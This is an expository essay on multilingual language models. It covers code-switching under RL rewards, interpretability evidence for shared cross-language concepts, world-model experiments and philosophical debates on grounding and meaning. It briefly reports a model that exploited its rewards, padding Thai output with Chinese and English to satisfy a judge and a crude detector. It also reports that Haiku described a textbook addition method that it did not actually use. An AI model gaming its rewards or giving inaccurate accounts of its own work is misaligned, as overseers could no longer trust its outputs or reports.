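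Forbidding mixing did less damage than we would expect if mixing were essential to good reasoning, but other results disagree about the size of the effect. *Beyond English-Centric Training* reports that a consistency reward raised the German model's consistency to 99.9%, but performance on school mathematics problems dropped significantly. *Magistral* (2025) reports that early versions of the French company Mistral's reasoning model mixed English, Chinese and Russian. Mistral translated a tenth of its English training problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward whenever the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. This almost eliminated the switching, and performance on reasoning tasks held up.

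The difference may come from how the developers enforced consistency. Mistral's model practised on problems in several languages and received only a small bonus for consistency, so it had the opportunity and a reason to learn to reason in each language. A model that has to stay in a language it reasons poorly in will do worse. If this explanation is right, mixing languages helps mainly by letting a model switch to a stronger language, and better training in the weaker one removes much of the advantage. The experiments don't establish this, because they also differed in models, data and tests.

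Consistency rewards can also fail to prevent switching. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined a model that received one reward for using the target language and another, from a stronger model acting as judge, for reasoning that matched good reasoning in English. Its solutions were supposed to be in Thai but often contained Chinese and English words. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to rely on its stronger languages to score well with the judge, while including enough Thai to pass the language detector. This mixture is what one would expect from those two rewards and a crude detector, though someone who saw only the output might think the model was deliberately choosing the best language for each thought.

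Switching is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence. The rewards made Chinese as acceptable as English, and a model that has learned both can drift between them without planning to. A generally intelligent system might switch languages when that helped, but so would a narrow system that only solved mathematics problems under the same rewards.

Unrequested switching is also weak evidence for or against understanding. Bilingual people usually switch when their listener speaks both languages, or in private thought. When a model reasons partly in Chinese while talking to an English speaker, the switch doesn't help the conversation, but it also doesn't show that the model has lost track of the problem. What the model does after the switch is more informative. If it derives an equation in Chinese, continues in English and reaches the right answer, it has used in one language a result it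 obtained in another. The knowledge barrier doesn't prevent this, because the equation is in the model's context rather than in its weights.

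## Inside the model: shared concepts and models of the world

A model might give one founding date for a school when asked in Bengali and another when asked in English. To find out why, researchers have to examine the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, and see what happens when they change some of them. They have used this approach to test whether a word and its translations lead to the same internal state, and whether a network that predicts well has built a model of what its training data describe.

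### How to read a network's activity

Suppose an LLM's vector for each token had only two numbers, one for meaning and one for language. "Small" might be (1, 3), the French "petit" (1, −3) and "hot" (−1, 3). Anyone who knew what the numbers represented could read a token's meaning and language from its vector.

Real vectors have thousands of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each one stands for. Individual neurons are often hard to interpret too, because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that occur when the text has some recognisable property, such as being in French or mentioning size. A circuit is a set of features that activate one another on the way to an output.

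Researchers can find out what a vector contains by training a probe, a small program that guesses some property of the text from the vector alone. If the probe guesses well, the information is there, but the network may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the vector and see how the output changes. In the example with two numbers, they would change (1, 3) to (1, −3) and check whether the network switches to French.

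Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used both steps on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, where they worked. They first trained a second network to imitate Haiku's calculations with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any time. They then traced which features raised or lowered which others as Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated California features instead, the answer became "Sacramento". If Haiku had only memorised a sentence about Dallas, there would have been no Texas step to replace. (The researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that worked alongside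 the two steps.)

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. It also traces circuits in an imperfect imitation of Haiku, so a traced circuit is a hypothesis about Haiku itself. Interventions are better evidence because they change Haiku's own output.

### The opposite of "small"

The same researchers had Haiku complete the sentence *The opposite of "small" is "* in English, French and Chinese. The French and Chinese versions share no content words with the English one, and the Chinese version also uses a different script.

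In the first layers, many features are specific to a language. The French word "contraire" takes up several tokens, which Haiku first combines. After that, mostly the same features are active in all three versions. Some represent small size and others the operation of finding an opposite, and together they activate features for largeness. Other features track the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in a French text. In the last layers, these language features combine with the features for largeness to produce a word in the right language.

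The researchers tested this account by replacing one part at a time.

| Part replaced | Features removed | Features put in | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Finding an opposite | Finding a synonym | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Concept | Small size | Heat | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Output language | Language of the prompt | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

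The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, yet they worked in French and Chinese. This is hard to explain if Haiku has a separate store of patterns for each language, because an English pattern for synonyms would then have nothing to act on in a Chinese sentence. The synonym features needed an unnatural strength of six times their activity in an ordinary synonym prompt. But they began to work at about the same strength in every language, roughly four times that activity, as expected if they feed into a common mechanism.

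The three circuits differed. Of 27 features that the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified circuits.

To measure how common this sharing is, the researchers took paragraphs on many subjects and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each pair of translations, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. If 60 features are active in English, 50 in French, and 30 in both, the overlap is 30/80, or 37.5%. Translations overlapped most in the middle layers and little in the first and last. Haiku showed more overlap than a smaller model, and the gap between the models was largest when Chinese was paired with English or French.

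Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated several of these case studies on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. They worked with the model's own neurons, so the features could not be a product of the imitation network. To study opposites, they used six words ("big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold") in nine languages, for a total of 54 prompts. They found tens of neurons whose contribution depended on the word or its general subject, such as temperature, regardless of the language. An automatic description of one neuron for "cold" includes both the German "kalter" and the Spanish "fria". Hundreds of other neurons depended on the language.

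They found no single neuron for the operation of finding an opposite, and none that controlled the output language alone. They identified the neurons by searching for ones that matched a label, and with only 54 prompts, a few will match by chance. This study confirms that Llama has neurons for concepts across languages, but they didn't repeat the swaps. For the question about Dallas, though, they sorted 23 neurons into six groups like those in Haiku, and changing the activity of five of the groups altered the answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, led Llama to name the capitals of other states.

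### A lemon becomes a book

Activation patching is a simpler kind of intervention that doesn't require features. Researchers run a network on two prompts, copy a vector from the first run into the second, and see how the output changes. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to translation in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. In the first prompt, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and in the second, the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers copied the vector at the end of the first prompt to the end of the second, one layer at a time.

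| Layer of the copied vector | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

The first layers' vectors made no difference. Those from the next few layers brought the output language with them but left the word unchanged, and later ones brought both. Llama had therefore settled on Italian before the meaning of the word reached the end of the prompt. (This order isn't universal. Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study that found the opposite order when models recalled facts.)

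The researchers could also change the meaning without changing the language. When they copied the vectors at the word for "book" itself, the output became "book" in Chinese. This doesn't yet show that the concept is common to all languages, because the copied vectors might have represented a specifically German concept of a book. Llama could then have used one routine to translate German into Chinese and another to translate French into Chinese.

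Dumas and colleagues distinguished these cases by averaging. If the vector for a word in language i is the sum of a common part c and a language part lᵢ, the average over k languages is

c + (l₁ + … + lₖ)/k,

which keeps the concept intact. If concept and language don't separate in this way, an average of German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian should be a muddle that no translation routine can use. In fact, the averaged vectors made the right Chinese word more likely than the German vectors alone did. Averaging over several prompts in the same two languages gave no such improvement, so the benefit came from combining languages. The researchers found the same thing in six other models. Llama could also write a definition of a concept from the averaged vectors, about as well as when it had the word itself.

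The improvement may be weaker evidence of translation ability than it seems. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) inspected a different model's outputs by hand and found that some gains came from a change in behaviour. For example, the French word "coin" means "corner", but the model often copied it into English unchanged. Vectors from other languages presumably carry the meaning without the misleading spelling, so the model translates a word it could have translated anyway. This weakens the claim that averaging makes concepts clearer, but not the main result, since the model had to be able to use the average in the first place.

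Nearly all the words in both studies were nouns, and Dumas and colleagues used only words for things people can picture. They didn't test words tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Whether the common language is English

Even if concepts are shared across languages, they might be English concepts. A model trained mostly on English could translate every question into English, work out the answer and translate it back. Wendler and colleagues found evidence for this in 2024 using the logit lens, which converts vectors from earlier layers into probabilities for the next token, as if the network had stopped there. When Llama 2 translated or repeated single words, its middle layers gave the English word a higher probability than the word in the target language, and later layers reversed this. Schut and colleagues concluded in 2025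 that LLMs tend to use representations close to English whatever the language of the prompt.

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) saw the same pattern with ordinary text. They gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages. From layer 17 until almost the end, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word. Similarly, when Llama 2 had to continue a list of numbers in the programming language Python, its middle layers pointed to "and", which could continue the list in English but not in Python.

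But the pattern depends on the training data. Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, leaned toward Chinese in its middle layers even when the text was in English. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, did not lean toward any language, and the tokens nearest its vectors were usually symbols with no clear meaning. Even so, BLOOM's vectors for an English sentence and its Chinese translation were more alike than those for unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers.

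The logit lens can only express a vector as a token from the model's vocabulary. If a concept belongs to no language, the lens still gives the nearest word, which is usually English in a model trained mostly on English. Wu and colleagues therefore describe a shared space that the main training language makes easier to read. They named their hypothesis after a proposed hub in the human brain that combines information from sight, hearing and other sources. They also found that English words were effective for influencing output in other languages. When they subtracted Llama 3's internal vector for "Bad" from the one for "Good" and added the difference while the model wrote Spanish or Chinese, the text became more positive, about as reliably as when they used "Bueno" and "Malo" or their Chinese equivalents.

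The most direct test is to train a model without English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small 12-layer models on mixtures of five languages in which English made up between 20% and 90%, and another on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages. If pₗ is the share of its activity that occurs in language l, the score is

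H = −Σ pₗ ln pₗ,

scaled to run from 0, for a feature active in one language only, to 1, for a feature equally active in all. In the model without English, the average score rose from the first layers to a peak in layers 5 and 6 and then fell, just as in the models trained on English. A shared space clearly doesn't need English. Harrasse and colleagues go further and call it a property of the architecture, but a 4-layer model with the same kind of architecture didn't show the rise and fall, so depth seems to matter too.

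English can still be privileged inside a model. In Haiku, features for largeness were more strongly connected to the English words "large" and "big" than to their translations, which depended more on additional features for the output language. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku's concepts are multilingual and that English is its default for output. This explanation fits the other results better than the idea that a model translates everything into English words. It also suggests how facts learned from English text could help a model answer an exam question in Yoruba without writing out a translation, although the task studied here, completing a sentence about "small", is much easier than answering a question on American law.

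### How much is shared

Körner and colleagues investigated when the shared space forms, using 26 copies of EuroLLM that its developers saved during pretraining. In their example, the model is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, and they insert a representation of the concept "mill", averaged over translations between other languages. The insertion counts as successful only if the model produces the whole word "moulin". From early in training, for most language pairs, the model translated inserted concepts correctly about as often as it translated the same words unaided, or more often.

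How well a language connected to the shared space depended on its share of the training data. The model largely failed to translate Swahili and Welsh, which its developers had left out. It did fairly well with Cantonese, which they had also left out but which resembles Mandarin. Of the included languages tested, Estonian and Finnish had the smallest shares, at around 1% each, but this was still nearly forty times Bengali's share of PaLM's training data. EuroLLM's developers had also added parallel text throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show that a shared space would form as early from incidental translations alone.

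Grammar is harder to share than nouns, because languages differ in what they require. An English verb takes an ending after "she" but not after "I", a Spanish verb changes for nearly every person, and a Chinese verb doesn't change at all. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied such endings in 29 languages and models from five families. They ran each model on pairs of prompts that differed only in the pronoun, then copied the output of one attention head at a time from one run to the other. (An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one.) They measured its effect as

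(patched − wrong) / (right − wrong),

where each term is the model's preference for the right ending over the wrong one. Suppose that this preference is 3 after "she" and −2 after "I", and that copying one head's output into the "I" run raises it to −1. That head then accounts for (−1 + 2)/(3 + 2), or 20%, of the difference.

In the 24 languages with such endings, mostly the same heads mattered, and they drew on the same parts of the prompt, such as the pronoun. In the four languages without endings, the important heads were less similar. English fell in between, and was closer to the first group for "she walks" than for "I walk". So the sharing follows what the grammar requires more closely than one would expect if all languages were just generally similar. However, the researchers used only prompts that the models had answered correctly, and every prompt explicitly asked for a conjugation,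 which is rarely how people use verbs.

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, challenged the idea that the middle layers are free of language. They gave Llama 3.2 1B 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the vectors for each language to find its centre. If a layer represented only content, the three versions of a sentence would be equally far from each centre. Instead, at least 98% of sentences were closest to the centre of their own language in the first, middle and last layers. A test with over 200 languages also showed that the language can be identified from the vectors at every layer. Even sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana", leaned toward Spanish from the fourth layer on.

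This result is compatible with the studies of shared concepts, because a vector can contain information about both language and meaning. With the two-number vectors from above, "small" at (1, 3) is 2 away from "hot" at (−1, 3) and 6 away from "petit" at (1, −3), so the words would form clusters by language. Yet "small" and "petit" have the same first number, and a later layer that used only this number would treat them alike. Martins and Dunn's result rules out layers that have discarded the language, which some earlier accounts had suggested, but it doesn't show how much the network uses the language information in its middle layers.

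Yuan and Su (2026) found a similar mixture in *Beyond Language*, which expressed 18 pieces of reasoning, such as a syllogism or finding a greatest common divisor, in English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. In five models, the similarity between vectors depended mainly on the form (correlations of 0.43 to 0.53) and much less on the reasoning (0.10 to 0.20). But 10 dimensions out of thousands captured the reasoning and almost nothing about the form. When the researchers replaced only these dimensions with the values from another form, 90% to 96% of the output stayed the same. Removing the same dimensions disrupted the output, which is better evidence that the models use them, because replacing so few dimensions would tend to preserve the output anyway.

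Yuan and Su also copied whole vectors from English prose into other forms. This preserved 65% to 73% of the ten most likely next tokens in mathematical notation, but only 16% to 22% in code. They attribute this to the difference between describing a piece of reasoning and carrying it out. However, copying English vectors into Chinese preserved only 27% to 50%, probably because it made English tokens more likely. Such differences in vocabulary may partly explain the gap between prose and code.

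### Othello, taxis and planets

A network could share concepts between languages while representing little about the behavior of the things those concepts refer to. One of the standards of understanding described earlier requires a world model, and the clearest tests for one come from small networks trained on worlds simple enough to check completely.

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a single move can alter much of the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network of the same type as an LLM on 20 million randomly played games, each given only as a list of squares. The network received no rules and no picture of a board, but only 0.01% of its predicted moves were illegal. When the researchers left out every game that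 began with one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still 0.02%, which shows that the network hadn't just memorised games.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's vectors. The best probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. To see whether the network used this information, they altered its vectors as if a disc had changed colour. The moves it predicted then fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were judged against the same board. This worked even for boards that can't occur in a real game, so the network must have worked out the moves from a representation of the board.

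The first probes had to be fairly complicated, which left some doubt about whether the network represented the board or the probes constructed it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a much simpler probe is enough if it tests whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, which is how the network records it. Researchers had been testing whether the disc was black or white, as a human spectator would describe it.

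A city's street map proved harder for networks to learn than a game board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal. In one trained on shortest routes, a probe could identify the current intersection 91% of the time, so by the usual tests that network had learned the map.

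The researchers then checked whether the map was coherent. If two taxis reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination, both should be able to continue in the same ways. The network trained on shortest routes passed this test only 10% of the time, and one trained on random routes passed 50% of the time. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. Because of such errors, replacing just 1% of the turns with detours reduced the share of rides that the shortest-route network completed correctly from nearly 100% to about two thirds. The network trained on random routes coped much better, presumably because it had seen far more routes that strayed from the shortest path.

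Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried the same with physics. They trained a network on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

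m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The formulas they found looked nothing like this, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

It would be unfair to expect Newton's law from a network that had only seen orbits, since Kepler also predicted orbits without it. The changing formulas are a bigger problem, because they suggest that the network had no single law, only a collection of methods that worked for particular cases. The same paper reports that networks trained to reconstruct an Othello board sometimes got discs wrong but arrived at a board with exactly the same legal moves. These networks had kept the information they needed to predict the next move but lost some of the other details of the board.

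These networks are tiny and were trained on only one kind of data, so we can't infer from these results how accurate the world models of current LLMs are. But the results do show that neither good predictions nor a successful probe guaranteed a coherent map. Vafa and colleagues discovered the faults by testing outputs in new ways, without tracing any circuits. Interventions identify which internal state produced an answer, which output tests can't do, but each intervention tests only the few changes that someone thought to make.

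### An unfamiliar way to add

A representation can be accurate, shared and useful without being like a person's. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel calculations. One produced a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. People also remember that 6 and 9 make 15, but few would combine that with a rough estimate.

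The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is more general than a memory of a particular sum. Besides arithmetic exercises, it was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations of scientific journals. If a journal was founded around 1960, the year in which volume 36 appeared can be worked out by addition. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two 9s, Haiku changed that year from 1995 to 1998.

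When asked how it had reached 95, Haiku said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is how textbooks explain addition, but the researchers found a different method inside the model. This isn't evidence that Haiku can't add, since people are also often wrong about how they reached an answer. But it does mean that when a model describes a humanlike method, the description is poor evidence that the model used it.

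The same caution applies to Haiku's concept of smallness. The swaps show that Haiku uses one internal state for "small", "petit" and their Chinese equivalent, but they don't show that this state contains everything a person associates with small things. They also can't show whether the state represents small things or only the words for them, which is a question of grounding.

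## Philosophical arguments: whether text alone can carry meaning

Researchers can replace Haiku's internal state for "small" with one for "hot", but this doesn't show whether the states are about size and temperature or only about words. Philosophers and linguists have given several arguments that the internal states of a system with only text could never be about anything but words. Some of these arguments imply that such a system will fail at something, so an experiment could refute them. Others depend on what we count as meaning or understanding.

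### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rule book for handling Chinese symbols. Questions in Chinese come in, the person follows the rules, and fluent answers go out. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this the classic argument against machine understanding. It has two premises and a conclusion:

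1. The person does everything that a computer does when it runs a language program, which is to manipulate symbols according to rules about their form.
2. The person understands no Chinese.
3. Therefore manipulating symbols in this way isn't enough for understanding, and a computer can't come to understand Chinese just by running a program.

The best-known answer to Searle's argument, the systems reply, is that the person is only one part of the room, and the whole system, including the rule book, might understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. Chen and colleagues allow for this possibility when they include "distributed systems" among the things that might understand. They ask, for example, whether the scientific community understands consciousness, a question nobody could answer by testing a single scientist.

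Searle answered the systems reply by saying that the person could memorise the rule book and leave the room. The person would then be the whole system and still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant. A defender of the systems reply can argue that the memorised program is separate from the person's ordinary knowledge. Asked in Chinese where they grew up, the person might follow the program and answer Beijing, but answer Ohio when asked in English. Both sides agree on everything an observer could record, so no experiment will decide between them.

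An experiment or a calculation can show, however, whether an LLM resembles the kind of rule book that makes Searle's story persuasive. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a system that mimics intelligence by looking up its answers in a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Even if only one in a trillion trillion of them made sense, a table with an answer to each would need about 10⁷⁰ entries, while PaLM had 540 billion weights. An LLM must therefore compute most of its answers from something far more compact. This rules out Block's table as a description of LLMs but doesn't affect Searle's argument, because his rules could be as compact and ingenious as anyone likes.

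### Learning from a dictionary

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the argument a different form, known as the symbol grounding problem. He compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from scratch with a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where looking up one word leads only to more unknown words. Harnad argued that symbols can't get their meaning solely from other symbols, and that a computer that handles only symbols has no other source of meaning. He concluded that some symbols must connect to something outside language, such as perception or action, for any of them to have meaning.

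The best reply is that the dictionary contains more information than it seems to, because the pattern of connections between words can match the pattern of connections between things. Suppose that someone learns from text only that north is the opposite of south and east the opposite of west. There are 24 ways to assign these four words to the four real directions, but the text rules out all except the 8 that keep the opposites opposite. If a friend then shows them which way is north, 2 remain, and showing them east leaves only the correct one.

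In a 2022 experiment described by van Duijn and colleagues, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a small grid world. GPT-3 could then handle direction words it hadn't seen in the examples, even when the researchers rotated the world, but not when they scrambled the directions. Unlike scrambling, rotation keeps opposites opposite, so GPT-3 had apparently learned the relations from text and needed only a few examples to apply them. In another study, the arrangement of colour words inside models trained only on text matched the arrangement of colours in human perception.

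These results are strong evidence against the idea that text reveals nothing about how the world is arranged, but they don't refute Harnad's conclusion. GPT-3 received the grid as a text description, so it was still only relating words to other words. Anyone who defines "meaning" to include a link to perception or action will say that the link is still missing, however well a model scores on the same test.

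### The octopus and the parrot

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this reasoning to language models. In their story, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. Its small talk is convincing, but it fails when the other islander asks for help in defending against a bear. The argument behind the story is this:

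1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside language.
2. A system that trains only on text encounters only one side of that relation.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it.
4. Therefore a system that trains only on text can't learn meaning, however large it becomes.

The octopus's failure with the bear is a poor prediction of how LLMs behave. The octopus learned only from two people's messages, whereas an LLM's training text includes many descriptions of bears, weapons and emergencies. LLMs can also solve some new problems, as Claude's gold-medal score on unfamiliar linguistics puzzles showed.

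Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, consider an octopus that has to tell which of several objects is a coconut. It knows how people use the word, but it has never learned what any of the objects are called. They accept that it would fail, but deny that this makes "coconut" meaningless to it. Before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, nobody could have identified water by its composition, yet the word already meant something. People didn't know what water was made of, and the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but in each case only part of the concept is missing. On this view, Bender and Koller assumed the first premise when they needed to argue for it. Both sides expect the octopus to pick the wrong object, so their disagreement is about the definition of meaning.

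In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who later disputed Google's story about Bengali, gave the sceptical position its most famous name when they described an LLM as a "stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) They meant that an LLM stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without any reference to meaning. The argument is that training teaches an LLM only which pieces of language go together, and people tend to find meaning in any fluent text, so readers supply the understanding they seem to find in an LLM. Much of the paper concerned the risks of LLMs, such as their cost and biases.

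The best reply is to challenge the first premise. Keller and Eisenmann call it a misconception that a simple training objective can produce only simple processing. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, but it has produced animals that protect territory and form social bonds. In the same way, predicting the next token may require a network to develop processes that the objective doesn't specify. Piantadosi and Hill similarly argue that we can determine what an LLM means by a word only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not from its design, training data or objective. This makes the first premise testable, and the circuits researchers have traced in Haiku are evidence against it.

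The premise about readers is sound, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, for the impression of a mind that coherent and responsive text can give people, even when they know a computer produced it. They add that this impression isn't necessarily wrong. People use much the same abilities to recognise real faces as they do to see illusory ones in clouds.

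Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, calls the parrot label an insult to people's intelligence and asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are unable to tell competent language use from parroting. This argument is weak if linguistic pareidolia is real, because all 800 million could be subject to it. The paper's informal experiment is more interesting. People and GPT-5 tried to write grammatical sentences with as little meaning as possible, and human judges found no clear difference between the two sets. One of GPT-5's sentences was "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins." A model that only strings together likely word combinations should find this task difficult, since likely combinations usually make sense. In preliminary tests, models fresh from pretraining could write that a cat barks at a dog, but struggled to write anything truly meaningless.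 They may be closer to parrots than the finished chatbots are, or they may be worse at following an unusual instruction.

### Meaning from relations

Piantadosi and Hill also make a positive case based on conceptual role theory, which holds that a word's meaning lies largely in how its concept relates to other concepts. This explains how people can understand "justice" or "perpetual motion machine" without being able to point to an example of either. It also explains why we would recognise very strange things as postage stamps. A country might make its stamps of glass, or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a scent. These would all be postage stamps if senders paid for them and attached them to letters to have the letters delivered. Nobody who learned the word had all these things in mind, so it's hard to see how they could have fixed its meaning.

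The equation f = ma similarly relates force, mass and acceleration without fully defining any of them, and most people who use it know little about what force or mass ultimately is. If much of human meaning consists of such relations between concepts, an LLM can acquire some of it by learning that people buy stamps, attach them to letters and expect the letters to arrive.

Text can teach an LLM these relations because people's concepts shaped the text. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements because gravity produced them, and a network might similarly work back from sentences to the concepts that produced them. Piantadosi and Hill also cite a 1980 result in which physicists reconstructed the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a single measurement repeated over time. This shows that a narrow record can contain surprisingly full information about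 its source, but they treat whether text contains enough information about human concepts as an empirical question. Piantadosi (2024) later proposed that vectors like those in language models are a good account of human concepts too.

Critics can accept that relations matter to meaning and still object that text supplies only some of them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even a theory that explains meaning by the inferences people draw has to include some interaction with the world. Someone who knows the word "cat" can go from seeing a cat to the statement "this is a cat", and from a statement about a cat to a suitable action. A text-only model has the connections between statements but not those from perception to statements or from statements to action. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that these are only some of the relations that make up a concept,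 and that their importance varies from word to word. This makes their argument stronger for an abstract word like "justice" than for a concrete one like "coconut".

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (Agüera y Arcas, 2022), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". He told Google's LaMDA model that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle and it broke. When he asked what broke, its answer was the bottle. When he then told it that he had dropped a violin on the bowling ball, its answer was the violin. The sentences have the same structure, so LaMDA had to draw on something it had learned about bottles, violins and bowling balls. Agüera y Arcas sees little point in debating whether this is only symbol manipulation if no possible answer from LaMDA would count against that claim. He would drop the idea of fake understanding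 until someone can distinguish it from real understanding.

Two good answers are weak evidence of how reliably LaMDA understood physics. The larger argument also leaves out tests other than conversation. The program LOOK-UP could match EQUATION's answers about falling objects within the range of its table, but anyone who read the code of both programs would see that only EQUATION calculates them. Claims about a system's inner workings are therefore falsifiable too. The argument is stronger against sceptics who require something like conscious experience, which no accepted test can detect. Even then, it shows only that their claim is untestable, which doesn't make it false.

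Agüera y Arcas supports his view with the example of Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf and wrote about colour. Pink made her think of a baby's cheek or a gentle southern breeze. She learned about colours only through language and her other associations, just as LaMDA learned about everything only through language. But Keller had touched cheeks and felt breezes. Her example shows that language can give meaning to things a person cannot sense, but not whether it could do so for a system with no senses.

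### Borrowed reference

Even if meaning does require reference, an LLM might acquire it from the people who wrote its training text. People today can refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having met him, and to the Andromeda galaxy without having visited it, because they belong to a community whose use of the names traces back to the man and the galaxy. LLMs learned the same names from text by that community. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue that an LLM's words may refer for much the same reason.

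This won't satisfy those who think that reference also requires a body with senses, or an intention to communicate. Experiments can partly test whether LLMs have anything like intentions. In 2022 Piantadosi and Hill thought it probable that LLMs implicitly plan their sentences, and Lindsey and colleagues have since found an example in Haiku. When writing a rhyming couplet, Haiku activates features for possible rhyme words before it begins the second line, and suppressing the planned word changes the line. This is evidence that a goal guides what Haiku writes, though planning a rhyme is very different from intending to tell someone about Peano.

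The claim about history can't be tested by examining a model. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an AI therapist that has learned about a patient named Alex. Another Alex, similar in every relevant respect, would have left the system in the same internal state. The therapist's circuits and answers would be identical either way, so if it understands only the Alex it has talked to, that must be because of its past. Whether the past should matter in this way is a question about the concept of understanding.

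Training on text written by other models can improve a system's performance, but according to Chen and colleagues it also weakens the system's historical connection to the world. On this view, a model could get better at writing about Peano while it became more doubtful that its use of his name refers to him.

### What a translator has to grasp

A good deal of translation can be done using only the relations between words, without knowing what the words refer to. Suppose we measure how similarly words are used in English text, and find a similarity of 0.8 for "dog" and "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and "car", and 0.1 for "cat" and "car". In text from an unknown language, we find three words with similarities of 0.1 for A and B, 0.8 for A and C, and 0.2 for B and C. Only one matching fits, so we can translate A as "cat", B as "car" and C as "dog" without having seen any translated sentences.

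Real languages match only approximately, but they have thousands of words, so there are many more relations to compare. Piantadosi and Hill cite 2017 work that aligned the word vectors of two languages and translated between them effectively, with no prior information about which words corresponded. If a program can do this, good word-for-word translation is poor evidence that a system knows what the words refer to.

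The history of machine translation points the same way. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, describes an early approach that analysed a sentence's grammar, built a logical representation of its meaning and generated a sentence in the other language from that. Such systems were very expensive to develop because people had to supply all the knowledge. From the 1990s, systems based on linguistic rules were overtaken by statistical ones, which counted sequences of up to about five words and contained nothing that anyone would call a representation of meaning. Neural networks later replaced the statistical systems, and they do seem to develop representations that are less tied to the wording, but they learn these from text rather than having linguists write them.

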